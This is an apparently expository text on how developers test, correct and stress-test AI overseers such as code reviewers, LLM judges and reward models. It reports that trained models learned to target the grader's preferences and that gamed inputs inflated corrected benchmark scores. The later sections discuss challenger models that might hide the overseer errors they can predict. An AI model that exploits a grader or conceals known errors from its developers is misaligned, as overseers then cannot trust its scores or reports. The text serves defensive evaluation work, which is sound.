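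Both sides expect errors to last longest where feedback is scarce, so they disagree less than they first appear to. The sceptic's argument gives some reason to trust a capable overseer on routine code, where it can learn of its mistakes from thousands of bug reports, but very little reason to trust it on a kind of sabotage it has never seen. A tester should therefore treat these as separate domains and not count a pass on routine code as evidence about unfamiliar sabotage.

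### Why the domain must be narrow

Even within one kind of work, reliability can change from one task to the next. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a simple economic model of this. Tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer wanders randomly up and down as one moves along it. The AI system knows the answer at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them. If a task lies at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the nearest known points on either side, the expected squared error is

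*d*₁*d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂).

The error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a wide gap.

The system in this model makes the best possible use of its information. A challenger that has only the locations of the gaps can predict that an error will be large, but not its direction, so the system is efficient relative to that challenger. A challenger with one extra answer can also predict the direction of errors in the gap that contains that answer. Suppose the system has the answers at two positions, 10 at position 0 and 14 at position 8, so it estimates 12 at position 4. If the challenger also has the answer at position 5, which is 14.5, its best estimate at position 4 is 13.6, and it can predict that the system's estimate is 1.6 too low. The extra answer gives it no advantage outside that gap, so a challenger can have a large edge on one narrow group of tasks and none on the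 neighbouring ones.

Gans also shows that average scores can hide how often people meet the gaps. He compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot, averaged over the walk, is 6.8 metres. When the known points are scattered at random, a typical task falls in a gap twice the average length. Doubling the known points halves the average gap, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the rest.

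If an overseer's reliability is uneven in the same way, the tester should draw cases in proportion to how often they occur. Taking equal numbers from each category would give too little weight to large areas that the overseer knows poorly. General benchmarks will probably also be a poor guide. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared on chatbot answers, but twentieth on questions with objectively correct answers. Training could also move the overseen model towards the middle of a wide gap in the overseer's knowledge, where a challenger that knows slightly more than the overseer has the most to gain. The tester should therefore look for such gaps and test them as separate domains.

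## Correcting the overseer while the overseen model adapts

Once a challenger has found a rule that predicts an overseer's errors, the developer can use the same rule to correct them. For example, if the code reviewer's flaw probabilities are 25 points too low on concurrent changes, the developer can add 25 points to each. If the work stays the same, repeating this will eventually leave no large errors to correct. But an overseen model in training changes its work to suit the corrected overseer, and this can expose errors that hardly mattered before.

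### Repairing one error at a time

Research on fairness offers a procedure for making these corrections. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, worried about cases like a lender whose predictions are right on average for a group of borrowers but too pessimistic about the creditworthy ones. They call a predictor *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated, within a tolerance, on every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection might include every group that a certain kind of simple computation can identify.

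This is close to the approximate efficiency condition, with groups in place of test functions. Adapted to an overseer, the procedure is:

1. Search for a test function *f* whose edge, E[*f*(*Y* − *p*)], is above the tolerance ε. If a betting strategy loses more than ε, reverse its bets.
2. Replace *p* with *p* + εf. If the result is below 0 or above 1, use 0 or 1.
3. Repeat with the corrected probabilities until nobody can find such a function.

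To see that this must end, compare the mean squared error before and after one correction:

E[(*Y* − *p*)²] − E[(*Y* − *p* − ε*f*)²] = 2εE[*f*(*Y* − *p*)] − ε²E[*f*²].

The first term on the right is more than 2ε², because the edge is above ε. The second is at most ε², because *f* lies between −1 and 1. Each correction therefore lowers the mean squared error by more than ε², and moving an out-of-range probability back to 0 or 1 cannot raise it. The error can't fall below zero, so an overseer that starts with an error of 0.09 and has a tolerance of 0.02 needs at most 0.09/0.0004 = 225 corrections.

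The monitor that gives every case a 10% probability needs three corrections. The challenger bets on the riskier half, where 18% of cases are bad, and against the safer half, where 2% are. The first correction changes the monitor's probabilities to 12% and 8%, the second to 14% and 6%, and the third to 16% and 4%. The edge is then exactly 2 points, which is within the tolerance, and the Brier score has fallen from 0.0900 to 0.0840. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues move a group's predictions by the whole measured gap, which would have corrected this monitor in one step.

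A correction can undo part of an earlier one. For example, raising the probabilities for all concurrent changes might make them too high for short ones, whose probabilities the developer had already corrected. The proof guarantees only that the total error falls, so the search in step 1 has to cover every group again after each correction.

The corrected overseer is the original one plus a list of corrections to apply in order, so it takes little more compute to run if the rules are simple. Searching for the corrections is the computationally demanding part. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that achieving multicalibration is about as hard as finding *some* rule that correlates with a given set of labels. That is the challenger's job here, and it can be extremely hard in general. Their guarantee also covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, so the corrected overseer can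 still make a large error on a very rare kind of case.

The overseer must be able to compute *f* when it judges a new case. If the rule depends on doubts the overseen model noted while writing the code, the overseer can't apply the correction unless it sees those notes too. The proof also assumes that E averages over the same mix of cases at every step. If the model starts to produce different work, the error can rise again and the limit of 225 no longer holds.

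### A judge corrected for length

The best-known correction of an AI judge was much simpler, and was made to the benchmark AlpacaEval. Its judge, originally a version of GPT-4, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The judge strongly favoured long answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

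*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used a regression to predict the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. It then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

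Unlike the multicalibration procedure, this regression uses no outcomes. It predicts the judge's verdicts and treats any effect of answer length as bias, so a model whose longer answers really are better scores lower than it should. The human votes in the Arena were the only outside check.

The correction also gave models a new way to raise their win rates. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of the length term lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

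Later checks were less favourable. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, compared several benchmarks on 20 leading models and found a rank correlation of 0.908 for the corrected AlpacaEval. LMSYS was promoting a rival benchmark at the time, and leading models are also harder to rank because they are closer together. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training from preferences, points out that the correction may be unreliable for a model whose answers are nearly all longer or nearly all shorter than the baseline's. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a fixed reply unrelated to the instructions reached a corrected win rate of 86.5%.

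Researchers still use the corrected judge, and *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) applied it unchanged to 12 models. But a developer who switches to another judge has to fit the correction again. In *Judging the Judges*, three judges preferred padded answers and Claude slightly disfavoured them, so a correction fitted to one of those three would make Claude's verdicts worse.

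The Arena's human votes needed correcting too. In August 2024, LMSYS added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to its ranking formula. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. By September 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* described a leaderboard that also controlled for how long answers took to load. Each correction covered only features that somebody had thought to measure. Cheerful answers may also sometimes be better, and a regression on votes can't rule that out.

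### Why a repaired overseer needs fresh cases

A developer who checks a repair on the cases that suggested it will nearly always see an improvement. Suppose an overseer gives each of 1,000 cases a 10% chance of being bad, and no one could make a better estimate. A challenger tries 300 meaningless patterns, such as whether the number of characters in a file is odd. By chance, about ten of them will appear to have an edge of more than 2 points.

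If the developer corrects the overseer for all ten, its Brier score on those 1,000 cases will seem to improve from 0.090 to about 0.085. On new cases, the score will worsen to about 0.094, because any change to an efficient overseer's probabilities adds error.

Statisticians have standard ways to allow for testing 300 patterns listed in advance. Repairs are harder to account for because each depends on the results of the last. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues face this problem because a multicalibrated predictor has to be right for each group at each level of its predictions, and those levels change with every correction. The safest remedy is to draw a new sample for each repair, but this uses many labelled cases.

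Their alternative restricts what the developer can learn from the sample. The developer submits a guess for the share of bad cases in a group. If the guess is close, whoever holds the outcomes confirms this and reveals nothing more. If it is far off, they give the developer a better figure with a little random noise added. This reveals very little about individual cases, so one sample can support many more repairs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this takes fewer labelled cases than drawing a new sample every time.

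This method could guide repairs to an overseer, but the final test should still use new cases from the model trained against the repaired overseer, because old cases can't show how the model has responded to the repairs.

### Why publishing an error does not remove it

In a market, finding an error often helps remove it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied what happens to patterns in share returns after academics publish them. An early version of their work covered 82 characteristics from 68 studies. Fortune (2012) reported that trading strategies based on these characteristics quickly became less effective. McLean attributed this to investors reading the papers and trading on the patterns, which moves prices closer to what the shares are worth.

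An overseer's errors don't shrink this way, because exploiting them doesn't change its probabilities. A paper showing that a judge overrates long answers gives developers a reason to train models that write long answers, and the judge will overrate those too. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on human feedback fell the most places in the ranking after the length correction, which they considered consistent with those models having exploited the bias.

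The developer therefore has to correct the error, and should normally do so before publishing the details. Delay does more harm with an overseer than with a market, because a model in training may exploit the error millions of times before it is fixed.

### What happens when the best score wins

An overseer's errors can average zero over all outputs and still be large for the outputs a developer keeps. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal value, and the overseer scores each one with an independent random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the developer keeps the answer with the highest score, that score will be too high by about 1.54 on average. The figure is 0.56 for two answers, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

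Suppose ten versions of a code change each have a 10% risk of a serious flaw, and the reviewer's estimates of that risk have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5.4%. A developer who picks the version with the lowest estimate will think it is safer than the others, but its risk is still 10%.

Public leaderboards have this problem. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, whose models compete there, but the experiment doesn't depend on the researchers' judgement. They also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of about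 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

An efficient overseer avoids the problem by allowing for its own noise. Suppose the answers' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten raw scores is then about 2.18 above average, but half of this is noise, so the overseer reports 1.09. In the first example, where the answers are equally good, it gives all ten the same score.

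This follows from the exact condition. Let *f* be 1 for the answer with the highest score and 0 for the others. If the challenger's information set includes all ten scores, *f* is a test function, so E[*f*(*Y* − *p*)] = 0 for an efficient overseer, which means its errors average zero on the chosen answers. The information set has to include the other scores because they may reveal something about the chosen answer, for example that the task was unusually hard.

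The approximate condition gives much weaker protection. If the developer keeps one answer in ten, an edge of 2 points averaged over all the answers could be an error of 20 points on the ones she keeps. If she kept only one in 100, the condition would hardly restrict the error. The tester should therefore apply the tolerance to the answers the developer keeps.

### When more optimisation makes the work worse

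In these examples, picking the highest score never makes the chosen answer worse than average. But if the overseer makes rare large errors, a wider search can do real harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a score of 5, while the rest have ordinary errors. A random test of 100 answers has a 90% chance of including no worthless ones. A model that submits the highest-scoring of ten answers will have a worthless one among them about 1% of the time. If it chooses from 1,000, it will have at least one 63% of the time, and when it does, it will usually submit a worthless answer.

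*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Human evaluation would have required a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language models against those, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the reward model used in training kept rising.

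For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. (More precisely, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The score peaks when log *d* = α/β − 1 and is back to zero when log *d* = α/β. So by the time the model has moved about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point, all the gains are gone.

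With better reward models, the peak comes after more optimization, but developers can't easily calculate how many labels they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality similarly rose and then fell in methods that train directly on people's preferences, although it used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, also found that preference training helped up to a point that varied by task, beyond which more training did harm.

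A developer can stop training before the peak, but she needs outcomes from outside the overseer to know where it is, because the overseer's own scores will still be rising.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Errors can also be rare because no sensible opponent would provoke them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it played at superhuman strength, but they lost to human amateurs.

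The main attack on KataGo was to get it to build a group of stones in a ring and then capture the group. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late, although people can easily learn to see it. KataGo evaluates Go positions so well on average that it would probably pass a test on ordinary games despite this flaw.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, adding positions from the attack to its training games. The new version defended well against the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Another new opponent, using a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

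The second defence resembles the repair procedure. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved program, for nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it with deep search. The third defence replaced the type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that version too.

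All the attackers in the nine rounds used some kind of ring. The differences seemed minor to people, but what the program learned from one ring did not carry over to the next. Correcting a code reviewer might similarly fix how it handles one kind of concurrency error but not a closely related kind. The tester should therefore retrain the challenger against the repaired overseer, because Go programs that had learned to beat the old attacks still lost many games to newly trained attackers.

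### Models that aim at the grader

The Go opponents aimed to beat KataGo, but a language model in training may exploit an overseer without aiming to. Højmark and colleagues, in their experiment with promises, found that a late o3 checkpoint followed whatever it believed the grader rewarded. They also tested harmless preferences in coding style, teaching copies of each checkpoint that the grader preferred one style and that users or developers preferred another. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to follow the grader's preference grew during training. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

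Repairing the overseer may not reverse this. While the overseer rewards the right behaviour, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same way as one that aims to do the job well, so training does not favour the second. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training might only update the score-seeking model's beliefs about what earns a reward. The model would then stop exploiting the fixed error but still exploit the next one it recognised.

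Training against a flawed overseer can also leave lasting effects. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is a reason to look for large errors before training begins, since repairing the overseer later would not correct the model.

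The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so released models may behave better. They may also be harder to measure. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes recognised that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test, and sided with the user.

### Challengers that hold back

A challenger may hide its ability to predict the overseer's errors. Adding independent challengers helps, because a developer learns of an error if any one of them reports it. They could include models from other companies, earlier checkpoints of the overseen model and human engineers.

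An independent challenger also helps when the original one tries to find errors but fails. In the nine rounds of Go training, Tseng and colleagues think three versions of the program looked unusually robust only because the attackers trained against them got stuck during training. They also trained a separate attacker against the final program, without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when the program searched a moderate amount, although training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

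But if the overseen model can predict an overseer's error only because it remembers why it wrote the code a certain way, an independent challenger from another company will miss that error. Leading models also make many of the same mistakes, so several challengers may overlook the same error.

Rewarding a challenger for accurate predictions gives it an incentive to reveal the errors it can predict, unless it predicts a larger reward for staying silent. In the earlier example, the coding model gets a reward of 0.95 for the concurrent version and 0.94 for the plain one. The difference of 0.01 per change adds up to 100 over 10,000 changes. A model that planned that far ahead would need a reward of more than 100 for revealing the error.

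The developer can weaken this motive by using a separate copy as the challenger and never letting the overseer judge that copy's own work. She can also train the copy to predict outcomes accurately on past cases. Neither step is certain to work, because the copy may still favour the original model's interests or resist the training.

The tester can plant known errors in the overseer's probabilities to partly check whether the overseen model reports the errors it finds. If weaker challengers find a planted error and the overseen model doesn't report it, the tester has reason to distrust the model's other answers. If the model does report it, the tester learns less, because the model may have recognised that the error was planted and still be hiding a real one.
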